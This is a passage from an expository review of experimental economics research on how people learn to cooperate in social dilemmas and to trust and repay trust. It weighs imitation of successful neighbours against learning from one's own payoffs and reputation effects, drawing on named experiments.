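- A copier has seen defectors earn more.
- An introspective player works out that defecting would have earned €0.40.
- A player with a target above zero is dissatisfied and tries something else.
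- A reciprocator retaliates.
- A conformist joins the majority.

In these experiments, defectors usually earn more than their cooperating neighbours, people who meet defectors earn little, and defection is common. A rule based on any one of these facts will therefore predict many of the same choices. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) uses a different kind of rule, in which players weigh their own payoff against a social norm, and reproduces features of experiments with more than 600 people.

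The rules can be told apart when all of a player's neighbours have made the same choice as the player, because copying can't explain a switch in that case. Introspection could, but in the German game it predicts more switching from cooperation to defection than the reverse, because defecting always earns €0.40 more. With β = 1.2, a cooperator who considered switching would do so about 1.6 times as often as a defector. In the experiment, cooperators switched in 28% of these cases and defectors in 25%, which is closer to random experimentation. But only 45 of the cases involved cooperators, so their rate is uncertain by about seven percentage points.

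*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) proposes letting people sit out the game with particular neighbours. This would help distinguish self-protection from a bad mood. At present, a player who only wants protection from one defector has to defect against everybody, so the two look the same.

But the more reliable way to separate the rules is to withhold the information that one of them requires. If people behave the same way when they can't see what others earn, they can't have been relying on that information. And if the experimenter decides at random who sees what, any difference in behaviour comes from the information, not from the situations people were in.

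### Hiding what the neighbours earn

*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports such an experiment with 144 people in Brussels, in nine groups of 16. It used the same 4×4 grid as the German experiment but lasted 50 rounds. In each pairing, players earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone saw their neighbours' choices, but only 80 participants also saw their neighbours' earnings.

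In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. A test comparing the full distributions showed no significant difference between the conditions in how often individuals cooperated (p = 0.60) or how much they earned (p = 0.13).

In a regression on individual decisions, however, people who saw their neighbours' earnings cooperated less, with a p-value below one in a billion. Midway through the game, the fitted probability of cooperating was about 33% for those who saw the earnings and 40% for those who didn't.

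The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first test has 144 data points and can easily miss a difference of seven percentage points when people vary as much as they do here. The regression has 7,200 because it treats every decision as separate evidence, even though 50 decisions by one stubborn defector are not independent.

If two decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the true standard error would be about 3.3 times the reported one. The effect would then be 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for significance, instead of 6.2. People in the same group also influence each other, which weakens the evidence further. So seeing others' earnings may have reduced cooperation a little, but this experiment can't establish that it did.

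The evidence on switching is more informative. When payoff gaps were small, people in both conditions changed their choice about 29% of the time. With a gap of 10 points, the regression estimate rises to 35% for people who couldn't see their neighbours' earnings and 44% for those who could. This analysis also treats decisions as independent, but the problem is probably less serious here because the payoff gap varies from round to round for the same person.

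People who couldn't see the gaps still switched more often when the gaps were large, presumably because a large gap usually means that their own payoff was low. Their response was about two fifths as strong as that of people who saw the gaps. Without this comparison group, the whole response would have been attributed to copying. The β of 1.20 from the German students may overestimate copying, because every student there saw the neighbours' earnings and so there was no such comparison group.

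Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people do imitate more successful neighbours, though they accept that seeing a large gap in earnings might simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel had found no effect of payoff information, but it compared participants who saw exact earnings with participants who saw averages, so all of them knew which choice was doing better.

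The moody pattern appeared in both conditions, so it doesn't depend on seeing what others earn. Even if the extra switching is copying, people also choose in some other way.

### Hiding what everyone else does

Contributions in repeated public goods games usually start at around half of what people have and then decline. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, divide the early explanations into two. One is that selfish but confused people gradually learn that contributing loses them money. The other is that people are willing to contribute if others do, but give up when others contribute less than they had hoped.

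Experimenters normally show participants both their own earnings and their groupmates' contributions, which makes these explanations hard to tell apart. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information. Their 616 participants, mostly Swiss students, played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Each participant had 20 units per round and got back 0.4 units for every unit anyone in the group contributed. The table shows how fast contributions fell, in percentage points of the 20 units.

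| What participants saw after each round | Groups | Fall per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among participants who saw only their own earnings and so had nobody to copy. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can learn from their own payoffs alone to stop cooperating.

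Showing players their groupmates' contributions made no significant difference, whether they otherwise saw nothing or only their own earnings. Showing them their own earnings as well as the contributions did speed up the decline, although anyone who understood the rules could have worked out those earnings from the contributions.

As an account of individual learning, reinforcement also fits that last result better than introspection does. An introspective player who understood the game would know that they lose 0.6 for each unit they contribute, and would need no feedback to stop. Most participants didn't understand this. When participants played one round with computers that chose at random, 82% contributed, even though contributing helped nobody. Only 25% knew that the most profitable choice doesn't depend on what others contribute.

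It also makes sense that learning takes several rounds, because someone who contributes 10 units less gains 6 but loses the whole gain if their three groupmates together contribute 15 units less in the same round.

Other studies have found similar results. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared several behavioural rules in games with different amounts of information. The rule that best explained how people played was that they try to increase their own income. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were made clearer.

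Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found across 237 published games that contributions fall faster where it is easier to learn that contributing doesn't pay. According to *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learn to contribute less even when their groupmates are computers that play at random, and even in groups of 12. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that access to one's own payoffs reduces long-run cooperation in a different competitive setting.

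This case for individual learning does not rule out copying high earners. Burton-Chellew and Guérin never showed participants what their groupmates earned, so they tested learning from one's own payoffs only against conditional cooperation. Participants who saw each groupmate's contribution could have worked out that the smallest contributor earned the most, but people who misunderstand the game are unlikely to do so.

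When people do have information about others' success, they seem to use it. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* reports an online experiment in which contributions fitted copying based on payoffs better than copying the majority or copying prestigious people.

To compare the two families directly, an experimenter would have to vary separately, within one game, whether people see their own earnings, others' choices and others' earnings. None of the experiments described here did so. The German and Brussels participants always saw their own earnings, and the Swiss participants never saw other people's earnings.

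### Some people look at success and others don't

An average over many people can also mislead if they learn in different ways. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) observed which information participants sought. They put 200 people in groups of five, who played several games for 20 rounds each. Before each choice, participants could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information, each either a groupmate's last choice or last payoff.

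In nearly 87% of the requests, people looked at either the choices of all four groupmates or the choices and payoffs of two. Only the second kind of request allows someone to copy the successful.

Three of the games involved other people's interests, and 145 participants asked for information at least once in each of them. Of these participants, 23 mostly looked at others' success in all three games, 69 mostly looked at choices alone in all three, and 53 were inconsistent. So only about one in six consistently sought the information about success that imitation in the Moran process and the Fermi rule depends on. The fee may have reduced interest in both kinds of information, but each piece cost the same.

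A month later, 160 of the participants returned, and most still preferred the same kind of information. The researchers grouped them by preference and had them play a cooperation game. Cooperation began at almost the same level, 36% among those who looked at choices and 35% among those who looked at success. Over the whole game, however, groups that looked at success cooperated significantly less. Their members tended to switch when they saw the other choice earn more, and in a social dilemma that usually leads to defection.

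People who looked only at choices were more likely to keep cooperating if more of their groupmates had cooperated. After defecting, they returned to cooperation 35% of the time, however many others had cooperated, so they weren't simply following the majority. This is the same moody pattern, although these people had chosen not to look at anyone else's payoff. They still knew their own earnings, so the pattern could reflect either reciprocity or individual learning.

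The mix of types may also vary between societies. According to *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making*, Chinese participants were more inclined to copy choices that had earned others more, while British participants tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did. An update rule fitted to students in Germany or Switzerland may therefore describe people elsewhere less well. A model that gives everyone the same rule may also fail to describe any one group of students well.

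## How do people in trust experiments learn to trust and to repay trust?

Trustors in repeated experiments learn mainly from how their own partners treat them. Trustees respond more to who will find out what they did, and they are much less honest when nobody will. Trustors may also copy, to some extent, how much other trustors invest, but there is little evidence that they look for the highest earner to copy.

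We can't tell from averages over single encounters whether or how people learned to trust or to repay trust. Someone who sends half their money to a stranger may have learned to do so from experience, picked up the habit from friends, or simply be generous. To tell these explanations apart, we need to see how behaviour changes when the experimenter changes the conditions. The table gives rough predictions for four kinds of trustee.

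| Change in the experiment | Copies high earners | Learns from own payoffs | Plans ahead | Cares about the partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers see what others in their role earn | Becomes less honest | No change | No change | No change |
| The same partners stay together | No change, unless others' rules for responding to a partner can be copied | Gradually becomes honest | Is honest from the start | No change |
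| Everyone knows which round is the last | Betrays in the last round after seeing others profit from it | Betrays in the last round after some experience | Betrays in the last round straight away | Stays honest to the end |

Trustors and trustees also have different things to learn. A trustor has to find out how likely trustees are to be honest. A trustee already knows that betrayal pays more immediately and can only learn how trustors will react later. In a single anonymous encounter, trustors have no later chance to react.

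### Games with a known and an unknown end

In *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006) studied 56 people who kept the same role throughout. Both players started each round with 40 cents. If the trustor invested, the trustee could either keep all $1.20, leaving the trustor with nothing, or return enough for each to have 60 cents.

Everyone first played 20 games in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, then 20 games of exactly five rounds. Each game was with a new anonymous partner.

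The 80% chance of another round was a deliberate choice. Against a trustor who never invests again after a betrayal, an honest trustee earns 60 cents per round, while a betrayer earns $1.20 once and 40 cents in every later round. Honesty therefore earns more on average only if the chance of another round is above 75%.

Engle-Warnick and Slonim drew up 18 simple strategies for trustors and 32 for trustees to find out what rules people were following. They counted the games in which each strategy matched every choice the person made. They then looked for a short list of strategies that together matched most games, and checked it on two sessions they had kept out of the fitting. The percentages below come from those two sessions, and they overlap because several strategies can match the same game.

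| End of the game | Trustors | Trustees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown | Invest until the first betrayal, then never again (67%) | Return, but keep everything for one round after a refusal (46%); return only in the first round (21%); keep everything in the first round (17%) |
| After round 5 | Invest until round 5 (42%) or round 4 (35%); always invest (9%) | Return until round 4 (43%) or round 3 (38%); always return (29%) |

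"Until" here means that the person stops in that round.

The 67% figure overstates how well we know the trustors' rule. In the two sessions used for fitting, the unforgiving strategy matched 72% of the games with an unknown end, but a strategy of always investing would have matched 61%. The two strategies differ only after the trustee betrays. A regression on individual choices gives better evidence that trustors respond to betrayal. In it, an earlier betrayal by the same partner cut the odds of investing by a factor of more than 40.

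Participants saw only their own partner's choices, so they could not copy anyone in their own role. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn conditional trust without imitation. But many participants seem to have thought ahead, so it doesn't show that people learn conditional trust only from payoffs. Strategies that stopped cooperating before the end already fitted the first ten five-round games well, whereas players who learned only from past payoffs would have had to lose money in the final round to learn that it was different.

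Strategies still changed with experience. In the last ten five-round games, always investing and investing until the final round were no longer on the list of trustor strategies. In the games with an unknown end, the share that matched the unforgiving strategy rose from 65% in the first ten to 74% in the last ten. But the five-round games always came after the games with an unknown end, so we can't separate the effect of a known end from that of having already played 20 games.

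A larger Dutch experiment also suggests that trustors have to be exploited in a last round before they expect it. In *Third-Party Effects*, Barrera and Buskens (2009) had trustors play three games of 15 rounds, each with a different trustee. In the first game, the extra drop in investment in the last round was small and not statistically significant. By the third game, it was nearly four points out of a possible ten.

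People can also base their plans on a mistaken belief. In the games with an unknown end, trustees became more likely to keep the money as the rounds went by, although the chance of another round never changed. Engle-Warnick and Slonim suggest that these trustees believed the game was more likely to end the longer it went on, like gamblers who expect a number to come up because it hasn't for a while.

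### What happens when partners and records disappear

Bohnet and Huck (2004), in *Repetition and Reputation*, tested how much trust depends on repetition and how much remains when repetition stops. Their 312 participants played two blocks of ten rounds in fixed roles. If the trustor refused to trust, the trustor got 50 cents and the trustee got 10. If the trustor invested, the trustor got 80 cents and the trustee 40 when the trustee was honest, but the trustor got 30 and the trustee 90 when the trustee betrayed them. Trusting was therefore profitable if more than 40% of trustees were honest.

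In the first block, one group met a random partner every round and another kept the same partner. A third group met random partners, but the trustors could see a record of what each trustee had done before. In the second block, everybody met random partners and nobody saw any records.

| First block | Trust, rounds 1–10 | Trust, rounds 11–20 | Honest when trusted, rounds 1–10 | Honest when trusted, rounds 11–20 |
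| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strangers | 32% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| Strangers with records | 43% | 19% | 55% | 18% |
| Fixed partners | 59% | 32% | 61% | 28% |

Records raised honesty almost as much as fixed partners did, but when the records disappeared, honesty fell to 18%, the same rate as among people who had never had them. The drop is hard to explain if honesty comes mainly from caring about the other person, since the trustors were no less deserving in the second block.

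The behaviour of individual trustees supports this interpretation. Among those who had met only strangers, people who were honest in the first block were much more likely to be honest in the second. First-block honesty barely predicted second-block honesty among those with fixed partners or visible records, so many of them had apparently been honest only because it was profitable.

Trustors responded to recent outcomes. In the second block, a trustor whose partners had all been honest so far was about 44 percentage points more likely to invest than one whose partners had all betrayed them. We would expect this from any reasonable way of learning from experience, whether trustors track their payoffs or estimate how many trustees are honest.

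Bohnet and Huck also conclude that trustors ignored experience from the first block if conditions had since changed. If so, trustors understand incentives better than a simple payoff learner, which would keep trusting until it had lost enough money. But the evidence is weak. The estimated effect of first-block experience was 31 points when conditions stayed the same and about 8 when they changed, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

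The study found that having been trusted had no effect on trustees, and Bohnet and Huck infer that trust does not breed trustworthiness. This fits the idea that trustees have little to learn from being trusted. However, a trustee's honesty can be observed only when a trustor invests, and the analysis had just 289 such decisions. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a large effect in either direction.

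Their most hopeful finding is that trustees who had been in fixed partnerships remained more honest afterwards. This matters for theories in which people acquire habits of honesty in lasting relationships and carry them over to strangers. But in a simple comparison the rates of honesty were 28% and 18%, and with so few sessions the p-value was 0.12 for the comparison with strangers and 0.09 for the comparison with strangers with records. The regression gives a much larger effect, but it applies to a trustee for whom every other variable, including the round number, is zero, so it shouldn't be taken as the size of the difference.

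Even if the difference is real, any habit that remained would have been too weak to make trust profitable, because 28% is below the 40% at which trusting breaks even. People who trusted a stranger after ten rounds with a fixed partner lost about 6 cents each time on average.

### Why might sellers gain from seeing other sellers?

In the studies so far, trustees never saw how other trustees were doing. Bohnet, Harmgart and colleagues (2005), in *Learning Trust*, let them see this in an experimental market where buyers had to trust sellers to be honest. The market worked better when buyers could see each seller's trading history, and it improved considerably more when sellers could also see one another's histories.

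The buyers in this market could also see the records, so betrayers did not necessarily earn the most in the long run. The result therefore may not contradict the copying models, in which seeing others' results should make trustees less honest.

Suppose buyers in the standard game avoid anyone who has ever betrayed. Over ten rounds, a seller who is always honest and always trusted earns 15, while one who betrays in the first round earns 3 and then nothing. If sellers compare single rounds, they will copy the betrayer, but if they compare whole histories, they will copy the honest seller. Copying spreads whatever is profitable over the period people compare, so better information about sellers can make it spread honesty.

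Copying high earners is therefore one possible explanation of the result. But there are at least three others:

- A seller may use other sellers' histories to work out what a different choice would have earned. This is introspection with better information, since a seller who has always been honest has no experience of how buyers react to betrayal.
- Sellers may follow the majority, whatever it earns.
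- Fair-minded sellers may be willing to give up a quick profit only if they can see that their competitors do so as well.

A rule that uses only the payoffs a seller has received does not directly predict the improvement, because it does not use other people's histories. The result therefore counts against the simplest form of individual learning.

A useful further test would be to show sellers one another's histories but hide them from buyers. Betrayal would then be more profitable than honesty over any period, because buyers couldn't punish it. Honesty should decline if sellers copy high earners, but last longer if they copy the majority and most sellers are honest.

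### Do trustors copy other trustors?

In the experiment by Barrera and Buskens, trustors could learn both from their own experience and from information about others. The 282 participants played in groups of four trustors and two trustees. In each round, a trustor received ten points and could send any number of them to their trustee. In half of the sessions the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and in the other half they doubled or quadrupled it at random without telling the trustors which.

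Each trustee dealt with two trustors at a time. In the first of the three games, trustors saw what the other trustor dealing with the same trustee had sent. In the second, they saw what a trustor dealing with the other trustee had sent, and in the third they saw both. In some sessions, they also saw how much those trustors had received back.

Barrera and Buskens use "imitation" in a different sense from the models of evolving populations. They say a trustor imitates by sending more after seeing another trustor send more, whether or not the other trustor profited. They call a trustor's response to how much the other trustor got back "learning".

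Imitation in this sense was the clearer of the two effects. With full information, the fitted model predicts that a trustor who sent five points in the last round and saw the other trustor send all ten would send 0.6 more points in the first game and 1.2 more in the third. A trustor who had earned five more points in the last round would send 1.2 more points in the first game and 2.2 more in the third. Trustors therefore responded to what the other trustor did, but gave more weight to their own results.

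The amount that the trustee returned to the other trustor had no consistent effect. Trustors with full information could have calculated exactly what the other trustor earned, and the copying models assume that people use such information. But in this experiment, these trustors seem to have followed the other trustor's choice without paying much attention to whether it had gone well.

Trustors may have taken the other trustor's confidence as a sign that the trustee was reliable. This would explain why they hardly responded to people who dealt with a different trustee. But it's puzzling that they would rely on this indirect sign when they could see the trustee's behaviour for themselves.

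Both trustors dealt with the same trustee, so they may have changed their choices together because that trustee treated them alike, rather than because they imitated each other. In the second game, the two still shared a trustee but could not see each other, so imitation could not explain it if their choices moved together there as well. Barrera and Buskens left the other trustor out of their analysis of that game, so this has yet to be tested.

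The other problem is envy. In the first game, trustors sent less if the trustee returned a larger share to the other trustor than to them. The model predicts that a trustor would send about 0.7 points less if the trustee returned half of the money to the other trustor but only 30% to them. A payoff copier would instead send more after seeing that the other trustor had done well. A high return to the other trustor can encourage a trustor by showing that the trustee is honest, but it can also annoy them because it is better than their own. These reactions may partly cancel out, which would make learning from others look weaker than it is.

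Barrera and Buskens found the opposite ranking in their earlier study, *Imitation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2007). They asked Dutch students to choose which of two imaginary fellow students they would trust to invest their savings. The descriptions varied in whether others had invested with the person and whether those investments had turned out well. Their choices gave strong support for learning from others' results and only some support for imitation.

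The students had no experience of their own with either person, and they risked no money. Good results are also easier to notice in a short description than in a column of numbers on a screen. The two studies suggest that people can use others' results when these are easy to understand, but often don't in a long game where they have more immediate things to attend to.

In *Trust in triads* (Buskens, Raub and van der Veer, 2010), two trustors also played repeatedly with the same trustee. Trustors responded to their own experiences and to the other trustor's. Barrera and Buskens note that the experiment did not treat imitation as a separate influence. Trustors who seemed to learn from the other trustor's results may therefore sometimes have been copying the other trustor's choices.

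In both experiments, trustees were more honest when the two trustors could tell each other what had happened, as we would expect of people who protect a reputation, but trustors failed to foresee this. In the Dutch experiment with groups of six, trustors invested more when they exchanged full information, sending 7.2 points instead of 6.4 in the first game. But Barrera and Buskens attribute the increase to trustors first experiencing better treatment by the trustees and then reinforcing its effect by imitating each other.

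Trustees seem to have based their choices on expected future consequences, and trustors on past outcomes. Most models assume the same update rule for both roles, so they would miss this difference.

### Fitting learning models to trustors' choices

Researchers can also estimate the parameters of different versions of a learning rule from people's choices and see which version fits best. Westhoff, Molleman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Developmental asymmetries in learning to adjust to cooperative and uncooperative environments* for 244 people aged 8 to 23 in the Netherlands, all in the role of trustor.

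Each participant played 30 single rounds, each with a different person from one of two groups. In one group 73% of the trustees were honest, and in the other 27% were. Participants had to find out which group was which. Refusing to trust gave both players 2 points, honest trade gave both 3, and betrayal left the trustor with 1 and the trustee with 5. Trusting therefore earned an average of 2.46 points per round in the more honest group and 1.54 in the other.

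In the model, a trustor estimates how likely people in each group are to be honest. After each encounter, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards what happened, where λ works like the learning rate α in Q-learning.

Westhoff and colleagues compared four versions of this rule, with and without a dislike of inequality, and with a learning rate that stayed constant or declined. The best version included a dislike of inequality and a declining rate. In participants aged 12 and over, the rate started near 1 and then fell, so they formed an opinion quickly and kept to it. Children aged 8 to 11 changed their minds throughout the game.

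All four versions assume that people learn from the results of their own encounters, so comparing them can't show whether that assumption is better than copying. Participants also never saw what other trustors did, so they had nobody to copy. The study shows that trustors can learn whom to trust from outcomes alone, and how the speed of learning changes with age. It can't show how trustees learn, because the trustees' choices came from people who had each made a single decision in an earlier session.

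The experimenters also made learning easier than usual by showing participants what the other person had chosen, even when the participants had refused to trust. Trustors get the same information in the models of introspection and Q-learning where trust recovers after a collapse.

Trustors who most disliked earning less than others trusted less, although people often think of concern for fairness as a reason to trust. Westhoff and colleagues measured this dislike in a separate bargaining game and found that it declined with age. The decline accounted for part of the increase with age in trust towards the honest group.

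A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose each point by which the trustee is ahead feels to the trustor like a loss of α points. Betrayal then feels like 1 − 4α instead of 1, and trusting is worthwhile only if the share of honest trustees exceeds

(1 + 4α)/(2 + 4α)

At α = 0 the share of honest trustees needed to justify trust is 50%, but at α = 0.5 it is 75%. A trustor with α = 0.5 would therefore rightly refuse to trust even the group in which 73% were honest. Someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that this trustor had failed to learn.

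*A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2006) also fits a model that covers both roles, using data from 28 sessions of trust games and market-entry games in which one long-run player faces a series of short-run players. In a trust game, the long-run player could be a borrower who deals with one lender after another. The model allows for players who only adapt to past results and for sophisticated players who take account of how others learn. It fitted much better than standard equilibrium models. Most long-run players were sophisticated, and short-run players became more so with experience.

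This supports the view that trustees plan how their behaviour will affect later trustors. The model does better than equilibrium models, which include no learning, but we can't tell from this whether it would also do better than a model based on copying. A fair test would fit both kinds of rule to the choices of trustors who could also see one another's choices and earnings.

### Honesty when there is no future

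In the five-round games of Engle-Warnick and Slonim, trustees returned the money 56% of the time in the last round, even though everyone knew it was the last. Their partner was anonymous and about to change, so returning the money could not protect future business. A trustee who planned selfishly would have kept it, and so would one who had learned from their own payoffs.

The 56% probably overstates how many trustees were honest by inclination. Many trustors stopped investing after a betrayal, so the trustees still receiving money in round five were disproportionately those who had always been honest. Still, some people clearly repay trust when doing so can't benefit them, as some trustees also do in single encounters. They did not repay often enough to keep trustors investing, because trustors needed a two-thirds chance of repayment to break even in the last round.

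A few honest people can also make it profitable for selfish ones to behave well. Barrera and Buskens describe a 1982 theory by the economist David Kreps and others, in which trustors are unsure whether a trustee is honest by nature. A selfish trustee then has a reason to act like an honest one until near the end of the game.

The last two rounds of a five-round game show the reason. A selfish trustee who betrays in round four earns $1.20, then 40 cents when the trustor refuses to invest again, for a total of $1.60. One who is honest in round four earns 60 cents, then $1.20 if the trustor invests again, for a total of $1.80. The trustor may stop investing anyway, so honesty in round four earns more on average if the chance of another investment is above 75%.

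This theory fits much of the evidence without assuming that people copy others or learn gradually from payoffs. It predicts honesty in early rounds, less honesty as a known end approaches, more honesty when trustors share information, and some honesty in the last round from people who are sincerely honest. It fits the behaviour of trustors less well, because they did not foresee the effect of shared information and needed experience to become wary of last rounds.

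Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *Trust among Internet Traders*, reach a similar view from experiments on online trading. They found that sellers' wish to be trustworthy was not enough to sustain trade without feedback. In their account, trust depends on both uncertainty about sellers' morals, which gives buyers a reason to take a chance on some of them, and feedback, which gives the less moral sellers a reason to be trustworthy.

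An experiment by Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher, described in *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011), measured how much the same people helped others with and without a reputation to gain. Participants could repeatedly pay 6 units to give somebody else 15. Their record of helping was public for half of the 80 rounds and private for the other half. Some helped even when their record was private, but they helped substantially more when it was public. This was not a trust game, since the recipient could return nothing, but the same method could be used in one to measure how much trustees' honesty depends on others seeing their record.

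People can build a reputation by trusting others. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, some trustors could see how often the trustee had been honest, while others could see only how often the trustee had trusted people when acting as a trustor. The two kinds of record increased trust equally. People therefore had a reason to trust even a trustee who was likely to keep the money, because doing so would make others more willing to trust them later.

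This makes experiments harder to interpret whenever people switch roles and others can see their records. A person who keeps trusting after several betrayals may seem generous or slow to learn when they are accepting losses so that others will deal with them later. Charness and colleagues think that people at first take a record of trusting as a sign of honesty, and later reward it for its own sake.

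If some trustees are honest by inclination, trustors can learn to trust strangers through either imitation or individual learning. In *Learning to trust strangers*, Courtois and Tazdaït (2011) analyse a model in which a fixed share of sellers gain more from honouring trust than from abusing it, and buyers copy whatever has worked well. If the share of honest sellers is above the break-even point, all buyers end up trusting, even though they know nothing about the individual seller. Because the model uses the replicator equation, buyers who learned slowly from their own purchases, like the Cross learners discussed earlier, should probably end up trusting too.

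In this situation, we can't tell from trustors' behaviour alone how they learned. The model also doesn't explain how people learn to repay trust, which is the harder half of the puzzle. It assumes that the share of honest sellers never changes, and its other sellers learn to betray every buyer who trusts them.
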